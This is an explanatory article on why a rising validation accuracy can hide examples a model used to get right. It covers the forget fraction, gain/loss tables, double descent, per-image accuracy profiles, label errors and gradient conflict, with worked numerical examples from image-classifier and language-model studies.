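# Why rising validation accuracy can hide competence that a model has lost

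## What validation accuracy counts and how gains hide losses

Validation accuracy is the share of a set of labelled examples, kept out of training, that a machine learning model gets right. Developers track it during training and usually take a rise to mean that the model is getting better. Accuracy rises whenever new successes outnumber new failures, so a model that is better on average may also have started to fail on examples it used to get right. For example, a classifier of animal photographs could improve on most animals and get worse at animals standing in snow, and the accuracy curve would show only the overall improvement.

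### Training and the validation set

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, the training algorithm runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 1,000 training examples in batches of 50, where an epoch takes 20 updates. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so anyone who kept one from epoch 60 can still test it after training has ended.

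How well the network does on its own training examples is a poor guide to anything else. Networks for classification can typically fit every training example perfectly, even when there are millions of them, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, and they can do so even when the labels are random. Developers therefore hold back a validation set, never train on it, and use it to estimate how the model would do on new inputs from the same source. (Many projects also keep a separate test set for a last check at the end. For the arithmetic below the difference does not matter.)

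Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct. Every example counts equally, so rare kinds of example hardly affect accuracy. Google gives the case of a subtropical city where it snows on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time but has no predictive power.

### Overfitting, early stopping and double descent

The classical worry about long training is overfitting. At first the model improves on both training and validation examples. Later it begins to fit peculiarities of the training set, so training accuracy keeps rising while accuracy on new examples falls. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending training where a validation measure is best or choosing the checkpoint from that point. In practice, a developer checks the validation error after each epoch and stops training once the error has failed to improve by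 some small amount for a set number of epochs. Dive into Deep Learning calls this rule a patience criterion.

Both ideas depend on a fall in the average, which seldom happens with modern networks. In *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2024) note that theory predicts very large networks should overfit as training continues, yet people almost never observe this in practice. They suggest that overfitting does happen, in limited parts of the input space, while the model goes on learning elsewhere.

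Sometimes average accuracy falls and then recovers. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for thousands of epochs. They found that the test error of sufficiently large networks fell, rose around the point where the network could just fit its training data, then fell again. They named this pattern epoch-wise double descent. In medium-sized networks, test error showed only the classical fall and rise, while networks too small to fit the data kept improving. The effect was strongest with label noise, where some training examples have wrong labels.

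In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after making 30% of the training labels wrong. For about 100 epochs, the network fitted only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels too, and its loss on test images rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell again before the run ended at epoch 100,000. Two networks with fewer layers, trained ten times as long, had no second descent. In a similar experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise eliminated the double descent.

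In double descent, validation accuracy can recover from a dip without the model recovering what it lost. In the image classifiers that Stern and colleagues examined, most of the images the networks got right in the second rise were ones they had got wrong before, and the networks never regained much of what they lost in the dip.

### Losing a competence and never having it

"Competence" here means answering a given example, or a given kind of example, correctly under a fixed test procedure. A model has lost a competence if an earlier checkpoint had it and a later one does not. The snow forecaster fails on every snowy day, but it has not lost a competence, because no earlier checkpoint would do better. Both kinds of failure look the same in a test of the finished model, so telling them apart requires the earlier checkpoint's answers. The distinction matters in practice because the developer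 may still have the weights that had a lost competence, whereas one that the model never gained has to come from new data or a different kind of training.

Researchers also use the word "forgetting" for two related phenomena, one of which concerns training examples. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, recorded a "forgetting event" whenever a training example went from correctly to incorrectly classified. The network trains on that example again in the next epoch, with its label, and gets another chance to fit it. Because the network never trains on validation examples, it can fit its whole training set perfectly and still have lost validation examples that it once got right.

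Catastrophic forgetting is the damage that training on new data does to what a network learned from old data. Engineers meet it when they take a finished language model and train it further on, say, legal documents. The cause seems obvious, since the old material is no longer in the training data. It is more puzzling that a model can lose competence behind a rising validation curve while the training data stay the same and the validation examples come from the same source. But the two kinds of loss are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Toneva and colleagues drew 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random, split them into two halves, and trained a network on the halves in turn, 20 epochs at a time. The network forgot some of the second half while it trained on the first, even though both halves came from the same distribution. Every batch is, in a small way, new data. When a developer keeps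 training a language model on new material, gains and losses can be counted in the same way by comparing its answers before and after, whatever the cause is called.

A model may still have the knowledge behind an answer it has lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) brings together earlier experiments in which a different prompt restored a language model's lost capabilities, and brief training on a few old examples undid some apparent forgetting. In what follows, "lost" therefore describes only behaviour, meaning that the model now gets something wrong that it used to get right on the same test. Accuracy figures cannot show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

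### Four cells

Take one validation set and two checkpoints, an earlier one from epoch *e* and the final model. Each example is right or wrong at each checkpoint, which sorts the set into four cells:

- **kept**: right at both;
- **gained**: wrong earlier, right at the end;
- **lost**: right earlier, wrong at the end;
- **never right**: wrong at both.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four cells for language models, written as 1→1, 0→1, 1→0 and 0→0. The name of the last cell is a little too strong, because an example in it was wrong at the two checkpoints compared but could have been right at a third.

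Write *K* for the kept examples as a share of the whole validation set, *L* for the gained ones (read it as "learned") and *F* for the lost ones. The examples that were right at epoch *e* are those kept and those lost. The examples that are right at the end are those kept and those gained. So

acc(*e*) = *K* + *F*  and  acc(final) = *K* + *L*.

Subtracting the first from the second removes *K*:

**acc(final) = acc(*e*) + *L* − *F***

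Stern and colleagues state this identity and call *F* the forget fraction. They compute it for every epoch against the final model, which gives a second curve to compare with the accuracy curve. In their terms, classical overfitting occurs when *F* exceeds *L* for some epoch, because the final model is then less accurate than the model at that epoch. *F* can therefore be large without classical overfitting, as long as *L* is at least as large for every epoch.

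For example, suppose a model gets 8,000 of 10,000 validation examples right at epoch 60. By the end of training, it gets 900 of the other 2,000 right but now gets 500 of the original 8,000 wrong, so its accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at epoch 60** | 7,500 kept | 500 lost | 8,000 |
| **Wrong at epoch 60** | 900 gained | 1,100 never right | 2,000 |
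| **Total** | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, but 500 of the 10,000 examples went from right to wrong, a forget fraction of 5%. Retention, the share of initially correct answers that are still correct, is *K* / acc(*e*), or equally 1 − *F* / acc(*e*). Here it is 7,500 out of 8,000, or 93.75%. Of the final model's 1,600 errors, 500, nearly a third, are on examples that the model got right at epoch 60.

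Authors report "forgetting" as a share of either the whole validation set or the examples the model originally got right, and the two are easy to confuse. Those 500 examples are 5% of the validation set but 6.25% of the examples the model got right at epoch 60. The gap between the two figures widens as starting accuracy falls. A model that starts at 20% accuracy and loses a quarter of its correct answers also has a forget fraction of 5%.

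Whether the 500 losses matter when the model is better overall depends on whether one correct answer can stand in for another. If the validation set is a random draw of cat pictures and nobody cares which cats the model recognises, the net change is the right thing to look at. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowledge is different. Knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another, and remembering a rule of one programming library does not help a user who needs the syntax of a different one. Most real validation sets probably lie somewhere between these cases. The case for looking at the cells is stronger when the examples differ more from one another, and when people already rely on the earlier model, because they will experience the 500 losses as things that used to work.

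### How much loss a rising accuracy leaves room for

Many different combinations of gains and losses produce the same totals in the table's margins, and therefore the same accuracy curve. A model that went from 8,000 to 8,400 correct might have gained 400 examples and lost none, or it might have gained all 2,000 examples it had wrong and lost 1,600 of those it had right.

There is a limit, though, and it comes straight from the definitions. Every lost example was right at epoch *e*, so there cannot be more of them than there were correct answers then. Every lost example is wrong at the end, so there cannot be more of them than there are errors at the end. Hence

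***F* ≤ the smaller of acc(*e*) and 1 − acc(final).**

For a model that is right more than half the time at both checkpoints, the second limit is the one that bites. This is the reason hidden loss, counted over the whole validation set, has less and less room as accuracy nears 100%:

| Accuracy at *e* → final | Largest possible *F* | Lowest possible retention |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 84% | 16% | 80% |
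| 90% → 92% | 8% | about 91% |
| 98% → 99% | 1% | about 99% |

These are ceilings, and real models should fall well below them, because a model reaches the ceiling only if every example it now gets wrong is one it used to get right. A developer can use the ceiling to decide when the total number of lost examples is too small to worry about. At 99% accuracy, the model can have lost at most one example in a hundred since any earlier checkpoint.

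High validation accuracy limits how much a model can have lost on the validation set, but not on kinds of input that the set leaves out. Even within the set, the few remaining errors may cover an entire class. If a 99% accurate model's errors all fall in one class that makes up 1% of the data, the model fails on that class completely, and it may have been perfect on it twenty epochs earlier.

Comparing a single checkpoint with the final model can also miss examples that the model got right at other epochs. Suppose the network in the worked example classified an image correctly at epoch 30 but got it wrong at epoch 60 and at the end. The image is among the 1,100 "never right" examples, although the model once got it right. It counts towards the forget fraction for epoch 30 but not for epoch 60. Counting every example that the model got right at any earlier epoch and gets wrong at the end therefore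 gives a fraction at least as large as the forget fraction for any single epoch, and usually larger. This count will also include more accidents, since a borderline example that flickers between right and wrong has more chances to be right at one of the epochs.

### When the losses fall in one region

The four cells don't show which kinds of input the lost examples come from. Five hundred losses spread evenly over the data, with matching gains on every kind of input, are churn, but the same number concentrated in one kind of input is a defect that some user will run into repeatedly.

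To see the difference, divide the validation set into groups that do not overlap and together cover everything: classes, topics, kinds of background. Any such subset of inputs with a shared property is a region. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the examples. The shares stay the same when the same examples are scored at both checkpoints, so the changes add up in the same way:

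**change in overall accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share × change in the group's accuracy)**

If a group makes up 2% of the validation data and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, this lowers average accuracy by 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point. Accuracy on the other 98% has to rise by just over one point to cancel the loss.

This can happen in the worked example without changing any of the totals. The group has 200 of the 10,000 examples. The model got 180 of them right at epoch 60 and 80 right at the end. With no gains in the group, that means 100 of the 500 losses were here. On the other 9,800 examples, the model went from 7,820 right (79.8%) to 8,320 (84.9%), so overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 84%. If the 500 losses had been spread evenly across all the examples, about 10 would have been in this group.

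Stern and colleagues coined the term "local overfitting" for such a decline, a fall in performance on new data confined to certain regions, whether or not overall accuracy falls. They treat a positive forget fraction, *F*, as a sign of it. *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025) keeps the same definition. If a region's accuracy falls, *F* must be positive, because the model has lost more examples there than it gained. But *F* can also be positive when no region has declined, because a region can lose a few borderline examples and gain a similar number. A forget fraction of 5% is therefore a reason to look for damaged regions, but finding them requires the group-by-group comparison or something similar.

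Sampling error makes a small group's collapse hard to detect in overall accuracy and easier to detect in the group's own accuracy. A validation set is a finite sample, and a different draw of 10,000 examples would give a slightly different accuracy. At 84%, the standard error is about 0.37 points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.7 points for a single measurement and about ±1.0 for the difference between accuracies measured on two separately drawn sets. The collapse of the 2% group lowers overall accuracy by one point, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance even if nothing else in the model had changed. An equally steep fall in a group a quarter of that size, 50 examples, would lower overall accuracy by a quarter of a point, which is less than one standard error.

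Scoring the group separately makes the collapse easy to detect, even when the group is far too small to noticeably move the average. With 200 examples in the group, the standard error of the change is around 4 points, so a fall of 50 points is about twelve times the standard error. With 50 examples, it is still about six times.

(Scoring both checkpoints on the same examples, as most developers do, removes some of the noise from the comparison of averages. It also means that the example-by-example record exists already, and that filling in the four cells takes one line of code.)

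The weights in the sum are each group's share of the validation set, and whoever assembled the set fixed them. If a group makes up 2% of the validation data but 20% of a product's requests, the same collapse lowers accuracy on the product's requests overall by ten points.

### A measured case

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) report an experiment in which gains and losses nearly cancelled. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, for one epoch on 256 medical examination questions from MedQA. Before and after training, they tested it on 512 questions from each of four tasks not used in training: science questions (ARC-Challenge), resolving ambiguous references in sentences (WinoGrande), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). They ran the whole procedure twice with different random seeds.

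Averaged over the four tasks and both runs, the model lost 3.56% of the examples and gained 3.61%, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. In a run of 2,048 questions, that is about 73 correct answers lost and 74 gained. Someone comparing only average accuracy would have concluded that the medical training had not affected these other abilities.

The experiment is small, with 16 weight updates in each run. Its training questions came from a different field than its test questions, so it is an example of forgetting under changed data. Some of the 73 flips will be near-ties. On three of the four tasks, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so a tiny shift in the weights can swap two options whose losses are almost equal. Other flips will be lucky guesses that did not repeat. Cho and colleagues report the raw counts without correcting for chance, and they say that such flips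 do not establish that knowledge was erased.

Their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was also mild, and harsher settings did far more damage. But even here the losses look larger when measured against what the model could already answer. On the three tasks where it started with at least 200 correct answers, it lost 5.74% of them while gaining 1.17 points on the medical questions.

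## Lost validation examples in image classifiers

The language model in the last experiment trained on medicine and lost answers in other subjects, so the change of material could explain the losses. Image classifiers allow a stricter test because a researcher can keep the training images the same throughout training and draw the test images from the same source. With this setup, Stern and colleagues followed single networks from epoch to epoch. Two years earlier, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) had averaged over many networks in *Deconstructing Distributions* to see how the chance of classifying a particular image correctly changes as networks improve. Both groups found some images on which networks do worse as they improve overall.

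### Tracing the forget fraction

The procedure needs only an ordinary training run with saved checkpoints. Each checkpoint classifies the same test images, and comparing its results with the final network's gives a forget fraction for that epoch. (Stern and colleagues use "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably.) The forget fraction starts near zero, because an untrained network has almost no correct answers to lose, and ends at exactly zero, because the final network is compared with itself. Any forgetting appears as a hump between these two points.

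The experiments used three image collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks included convolutional networks (ResNet, DenseNet, ConvNeXt), which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers (ViT, MaxViT), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The rule for updating the weights was either SGD or AdamW, and the learning rate fell either smoothly or in steps. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the runs lasted 200 epochs and used random crops and flips of the training images, a standard defence against overfitting. The ImageNet networks used recommended settings from public code, so poor training is unlikely to explain what they lost.

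Every network lost some test images. Stern and colleagues publish the forget fractions as curves and give no table of peak values, but the ceiling derived earlier (a network cannot have lost more images than it gets wrong at the end) gives a sense of scale:

| Images | Network | Final accuracy | Largest possible forget fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
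| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet | ViT (base) | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | MaxViT (tiny) | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt (large) | 82.9% | 17.1% |

### Runs with wrong training labels

In one set of runs, Stern and colleagues changed a random 20% of the training labels to other classes and left the test labels unchanged. This produced double descent, with test accuracy dipping while the network memorised the wrong labels.

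A plot of two curves indicates that the second rise came mostly from newly learned images rather than relearned ones. One curve is ordinary test accuracy. The other counts only the correct answers that the final network also gives (*K* in the four-cell table), so the gap between the curves at any epoch is the forget fraction. If the second rise had come mostly from relearning images lost in the dip, the final network would be right on nearly every image that was classified correctly before the dip, and the gap before the dip would be small. That gap was large on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

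On CIFAR-100, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy got 68.2% of the test images right, while the final network got 65.4% right. The forget fraction at that checkpoint must therefore be at least 2.8% of the test images. It is larger by one image for every image that the network got wrong at the checkpoint but right at the end of training.

The runs with wrong labels also used a different learning rate schedule. The rate started ten times higher, at 0.1, and jumped back up every 40 epochs, whereas in the clean runs it fell smoothly once. A sudden rise in the learning rate moves the weights a long way, which can by itself make a model misclassify examples it used to get right. Stern and colleagues found more forgetting with wrong labels than without, but some of that difference may come from the schedule.

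### Runs with clean labels

Without added label noise, validation accuracy ended training at or near its peak. On CIFAR-100, the final ResNet-18 scored 78.07% and the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy scored 78.13%. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 64.95% and 65.44%. The CIFAR-100 difference is negligible. The TinyImageNet difference is about half a point and could be chance, since the two figures have standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points. A developer looking at these accuracy curves would see little reason to stop early or investigate further, yet the forget fraction rose well above zero in these runs too. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern and colleagues add the two-curve plot for a run with no dip in accuracy, and the gap between the curves appears there too.

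If this is a form of overfitting, theory predicts that it should get worse with larger networks and with less training data. Stern and colleagues tested both. When they trained ConvNeXt on ImageNet in three sizes, the forget fraction grew with size, but accuracy barely changed (83.21% for the small network, 83.31% for the base and 82.92% for the large). Comparing the networks by accuracy alone would therefore miss the difference. Mixing the predictions of earlier checkpoints into the final network's improved the large network's accuracy by about one point but didn't improve the small one's, which suggests that the larger losses included usable answers.

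A larger network may get more images right in the middle of training, which would give it more correct answers that it could later lose. Retention would adjust for this, but the comparison uses the raw forget fraction.

The result on training data has a similar problem. Stern and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images and found a much larger forget fraction with only 10%. But a network trained on a tenth of the data also ends up with many more errors, which raises the ceiling on its forget fraction and could explain some of the increase. The ConvNeXt comparison is better evidence because its ceilings are within half a point of one another.

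### Could the losses be flicker?

Near the boundary between two classes, a small change in the weights can flip an answer, and the flip may mean nothing. If most lost examples are of this kind, the forget fraction mainly measures how unsteady the network is. Stern and colleagues reject this explanation because many of the final network's errors had been correct answers for much of the training. The fullest version of the argument is in an earlier paper on the same experiments, Stern and Weinshall (2023), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*. It has two parts, both based on clean runs whose validation accuracy showed no overfitting:

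- A large fraction of the test images that the network got wrong at the end had been right for more than a quarter of the training, which in a 200-epoch run means more than 50 epochs.
- When they recorded the last epoch at which the network got each of these images right, a large fraction of the dates fell within a span of about 50 epochs. They had expected random losses to be spread out.

The first finding rules out blind guessing, because a guesser choosing among 100 classes would be right only about twice in 200 epochs. It does not rule out a network that keeps switching between two or three plausible classes throughout training. If the network has an independent 30% chance of classifying an image correctly at every epoch, it will be right in about 60 of the 200 epochs, which passes the test, and it will probably be wrong at the end. But it hasn't lost any competence on that image, because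 its chance of getting it right never changed.

The epochs at which images were last classified correctly are more informative, but when they cluster matters more than how tightly. If an image has a constant 30% chance of being classified correctly at each epoch and is wrong at the end, there is about a 97% chance that it was last right within the final ten epochs. Steady flicker therefore produces a tight cluster near the end of training. The falling learning rate would move that cluster somewhat earlier, because under the smooth schedule the rate is below 1% of its starting value by epoch 190, so the weights hardly move and most answers stay the same. Flicker thus predicts a late cluster, and a cluster in the middle of training would be hard to explain by flicker. Stern and Weinshall argue from the narrowness of the cluster, which does not distinguish flicker from lost competence.

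Some of the losses are probably still real. Constant flicker does not explain why the forget fraction grows with network size at equal accuracy, unless larger networks also flicker more. But the share of lost examples that reflects a lasting change could be anywhere from modest to nearly all, and a single training run cannot narrow that range much.

### From lost examples to regions

The term "local overfitting" also implies that the losses are concentrated in particular regions. Stern and colleagues identified individual lost images but did not sort them by class, background or any other property to see whether they cluster. Their illustration of local overfitting shows an imaginary two-class problem in which the final boundary leaves one point on the wrong side.

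Stern and Weinshall take the clustering of dates as a hint that the network forgot whole subregions during those epochs. But images can become misclassified at the same time without having anything in common, for instance because a change in the learning rate affected many borderline cases. They left the description of the forgotten examples to future work. The 2024 paper began that work by comparing them with the examples that a much simpler linear model forgets, and found a significant overlap.

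Another paper from the same group gives some reason to doubt that particular regions of the input space are prone to forgetting. In *United We Stand* (2023), Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall trained several networks on the same task and measured how far they agreed at each epoch. The networks agreed less on wrong answers caused by overfitting than on correct answers. If some regions were prone to forgetting, we would expect separately trained networks to fail there together. The finding doesn't rule this out, because networks can fail on the same image with different wrong answers or at different epochs, but it suggests that a good part of what one network loses is specific to that network.

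In at least one case, networks lose the ability to classify a kind of input that someone can describe in advance, although the input is artificial. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on images from one class, edited so that their simple statistics matched those of another class. The first-order version matched the average pixel values, and the second-order version also matched how pairs of pixels vary together. An answer counted as correct if it named the class whose statistics the image had been given. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt networks scored more than 40% on the second-order images after 1,024 training steps, where guessing would score 10%. With further training the score fell, often to below 10%.

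So networks can stop giving the labelled answer for an entire category of input together. In this case the change is an improvement, because a frog with the colour statistics of a truck is still a frog, and the network has stopped answering "truck". Whether a change like this counts as a loss depends on the label that defines a correct answer, and the same issue comes up with real photographs.

### Accuracy profiles

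Kaplun and colleagues trained many networks in the same way from different random starts and measured what fraction of them classified a given image correctly at each stage of training. Plotting that fraction against the networks' average accuracy on the whole test set gives the image's accuracy profile. For example, the profile at 70% is the chance that a network with 70% overall accuracy gets that image right.

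For CIFAR-10 they trained 50 networks for 30 epochs, each on its own random selection of 10,000 training images, and tested them twice per epoch. For ImageNet they trained ten networks of each design for 90 epochs. The profiles fell into four rough types:

- **easy**: even poor networks get the image right;
- **hard**: even the best ones fail;
- **compatible**: the image's accuracy follows the overall accuracy;
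- **non-monotone**: the image's accuracy falls over some stretch while overall accuracy rises.

They sorted images into the last type with a score that adds up all the falls in a profile *A*(*p*) and ignores the rises:

**score = ∫ max(0, −d*A*/d*p*) d*p***, taken over overall accuracy *p* from 0 to 1.

A profile that climbs to 80%, drops to 50% and recovers to 90% scores 0.3. Kaplun and colleagues counted an image as non-monotone if it scored above 0.1, and a significant fraction of the images in standard datasets qualified. The proportions were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which have quite different designs.

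Averaging across networks smooths out random flicker in the answers, which a single run cannot rule out. If every network gets an image right 30% of the time, its profile stays flat at 30%, however often the individual answers change. A real fall in the profile means that fewer networks get the image right than before, so the loss recurs across random starts. However, profiles miss losses that occur in only one network, which the forget fraction would count.

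The 0.1 threshold is low, though, given the sampling noise. The standard error of a pointwise accuracy near 50% is about 16 percentage points with ten networks and about 7 with 50. Because the score adds up falls in accuracy without subtracting rises, noise can only increase it on average. Kaplun and colleagues reduced the noise by smoothing the CIFAR-10 profiles, but it may still account for all of an image's score of 0.12. It almost certainly doesn't account for all of a score of 0.5.

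Kaplun and colleagues show that non-monotone images, with their clear falls in accuracy, contradict a simple model of learning. In this model, each network has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Raising *s* improves the odds on every image, so if networks learned this way, a rise in average accuracy could not hide a decline on any image.

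### A set of images where accuracy falls

A few odd images could be curiosities, so Kaplun and colleagues set out to collect enough of them for a test set of its own. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 that combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet ones. They then selected in three steps:

1. To remove wrongly labelled and ambiguous images, they kept only those that a version of CLIP fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. CLIP is a large model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions.
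2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed each remaining image's non-monotonicity score.
3. From each of the ten classes they took the 100 images with the highest scores.

The result is CIFAR-10-Neg, a balanced set of 1,000 images. As standard networks improved from 60% to 80% on the CIFAR-10 test set, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by nearly 20 points. A developer tracking only CIFAR-10 test accuracy would have missed this decline.

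The selection method guarantees some of the fall in accuracy on this set, at least for the networks used to rank the images, because it keeps the images on which their accuracy fell most. Some of those images will have ranked high by luck, so the fall should be smaller on new networks. But accuracy also fell for DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, so luck in the ranking cannot explain the result. Something in the images makes networks of different designs lose accuracy on them as they train on CIFAR-10.

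CIFAR-10-Neg holds the most extreme images from each class, so it can't show how common such losses are, and its 20-point fall doesn't measure how much an average class or topic declines. Most, if not all, of its images also come from outside the CIFAR-10 test set, so most of these losses were on inputs that the CIFAR-10 average never covered, rather than hidden within that average. The non-monotone images within the ordinary test sets are closer to the hidden losses that the forget fraction counts.

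### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

A mislabelled image can become a lost example even when the network has lost no competence. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky", a weak network that answers "husky" is marked correct, and a better one that answers "wolf" is marked wrong. Kaplun and colleagues say that accuracy on such images will naturally fall as networks improve, so they used CLIP to filter them out.

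Stern and colleagues added no wrong labels to their test sets, but the standard test sets already contain some. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. A ConvNeXt with 83% accuracy is marked wrong on 17% of the images. If it predicted the true class for all of the mislabelled 6%, those images would make up about a third of its recorded errors, and any for which an earlier checkpoint had predicted the incorrect label would count as forgotten.

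Label errors can also hide a loss. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) points out that the collectors gathered training and validation images in the same way, so both sets contain similar mistakes, which large networks learn. When a network switches from the true class to the wrong recorded one, the change counts as a gain in accuracy. This fits another result from Northcutt and colleagues, who found that on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 beats the larger ResNet-50 if originally mislabelled images become 6% more common. Wrong labels could therefore make the forget fraction either too high or too low, depending on whether the errors are scattered or systematic.

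Ambiguous images are harder to remove. One of Kaplun and colleagues' examples is a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which shifts their predictions away from the label, though neither answer is really wrong. An image like this can pass the CLIP filter when CLIP predicts the labelled object, so CIFAR-10-Neg probably still contains a few. Kaplun and colleagues think label problems account for some but not all of the falls.

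Their experiments with pretrained networks support this. They trained networks on a shrunken version of ImageNet for 100 epochs, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for three epochs with 5,000 images, and compared them with networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, pretraining removed almost all of the non-monotone profiles, even when they compared networks with the same overall accuracy. Both kinds of network were tested on the same images and labels. If wrong labels had caused most of the falls, the pretrained networks should have shown them too, because they also got better at naming the true class, which counts as an error when the label is wrong.

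On CIFAR-10-Neg, the accuracy of pretrained networks rose along with their CIFAR-10 accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because fine-tuned CLIP scores 100% there by design, since the filter removed every image it got wrong, and the other pretrained networks may already have been trained on some of the ImageNet pictures. Three epochs of fine-tuning also leave less opportunity to lose anything than 30 epochs of training from scratch. Still, weaker networks get these images right early in training and pretrained ones keep getting them right, so the images are not too difficult to learn. Kaplun and colleagues conclude that current training is suboptimal in this respect and may be fixable.

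## Why further training breaks answers that were right

A training update changes the weights to lower the average loss on a batch of examples, without protecting answers that are already right. Researchers have described three ways a network can lose a correct answer as a result. The gradients of different examples can conflict, so that an update that improves one answer makes another worse. The network can learn features of the data at different speeds, and a later feature can override an earlier one. Or the network can memorise a wrong or unusual label and then get similar inputs wrong. These explanations overlap, because whenever small updates break an answer, some gradients have conflicted. The first explanation describes what happens in a single step, and the other two describe where the conflict comes from.

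### What one update does to each example

The gradient of an example's loss has one number per weight, and together these numbers give the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Write *g*ᵢ for the gradient of example *i* and *g*_mean for the average gradient over the training examples. An update moves the weights a small distance against *g*_mean. If the step size is η, the loss on example *i* changes by roughly

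**change in loss of *i* ≈ −η (*g*ᵢ · *g*_mean)**

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the product is positive, the loss on example *i* falls. If it is negative, the loss rises. The average training loss changes by about −η (*g*_mean · *g*_mean), which is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the average however many individual losses go up.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss gradient is (1, 0) for 95% of the training examples and (−1, 0.5) for the other 5%. The average gradient is (0.90, 0.025), so the rare group has little effect on it. The dot product of each group's gradient with the average is 0.90 for the common group and −0.8875 for the rare one. With a step size of 0.1, the common group's loss therefore falls by about 0.090 and the rare group's rises by about 0.089, while the average loss falls by about 0.081.

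An answer can stay right while its loss rises. With two classes and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the answer becomes wrong when the loss passes about 0.69, because the model then gives the right class less than half the probability. If the rare group started at a loss of 0.5 and the gradients stayed the same, its answers would become wrong on the third step.

In practice the gradients change. As the model fits the common group, that group's gradient shrinks, and once it is down to about a fifteenth of its original length, the rare group's loss starts to fall again. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, give the general condition for two classes. Let *C* be the length of the other class's total gradient divided by the length of this class's, and α the angle between them. With small steps, this class's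 loss falls only if

**1 + *C* cos α > 0.**

If the two gradients are equally long, the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. In the example, *C* is 17 for the rare group and cos α is −0.89, so the left side is about −14.

They tested this on data with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other. Almost at once, the network got every majority example right and every minority example wrong. When they rescaled the two class gradients to equal length, the minority class no longer dropped. After about 200 epochs, the rescaled version had passed the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500. (This worked when each update used the whole training set. A small random batch has few minority examples, so their average gradient points in a noisy direction, and equal lengths were not enough.)

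Two later experiments found the same early rise in loss on the minority class. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that minority accuracy fell to 0% before recovering, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) found that giving minority examples more weight in the loss made both classes improve together.

All three experiments began with untrained networks, so any correct answers lost on the minority class had been lucky guesses. The experiments show that a class can get worse while the average improves, and the rescaling result shows that the gradient lengths are responsible. They don't show that this also destroys a competence the network has learned, but it could, because the condition depends on the gradients and not on class sizes as such. Francazi and colleagues point out that a difference in difficulty between classes could have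 the same effect as a difference in size.

### Why a validation example may not recover

The minority class recovered in these experiments because its examples were in the training set. Once the majority's gradient had shrunk, the minority's gradient made up most of the average gradient, so training reduced the minority's loss again.

A validation example has no such pull on the weights, because *g*_mean is computed from the training examples alone. If its loss rises, it falls again only if training examples with similar gradients move the weights the right way. We should therefore expect the model to keep its right answers fairly reliably on validation examples that resemble many training examples, and to lose them more often on isolated ones.

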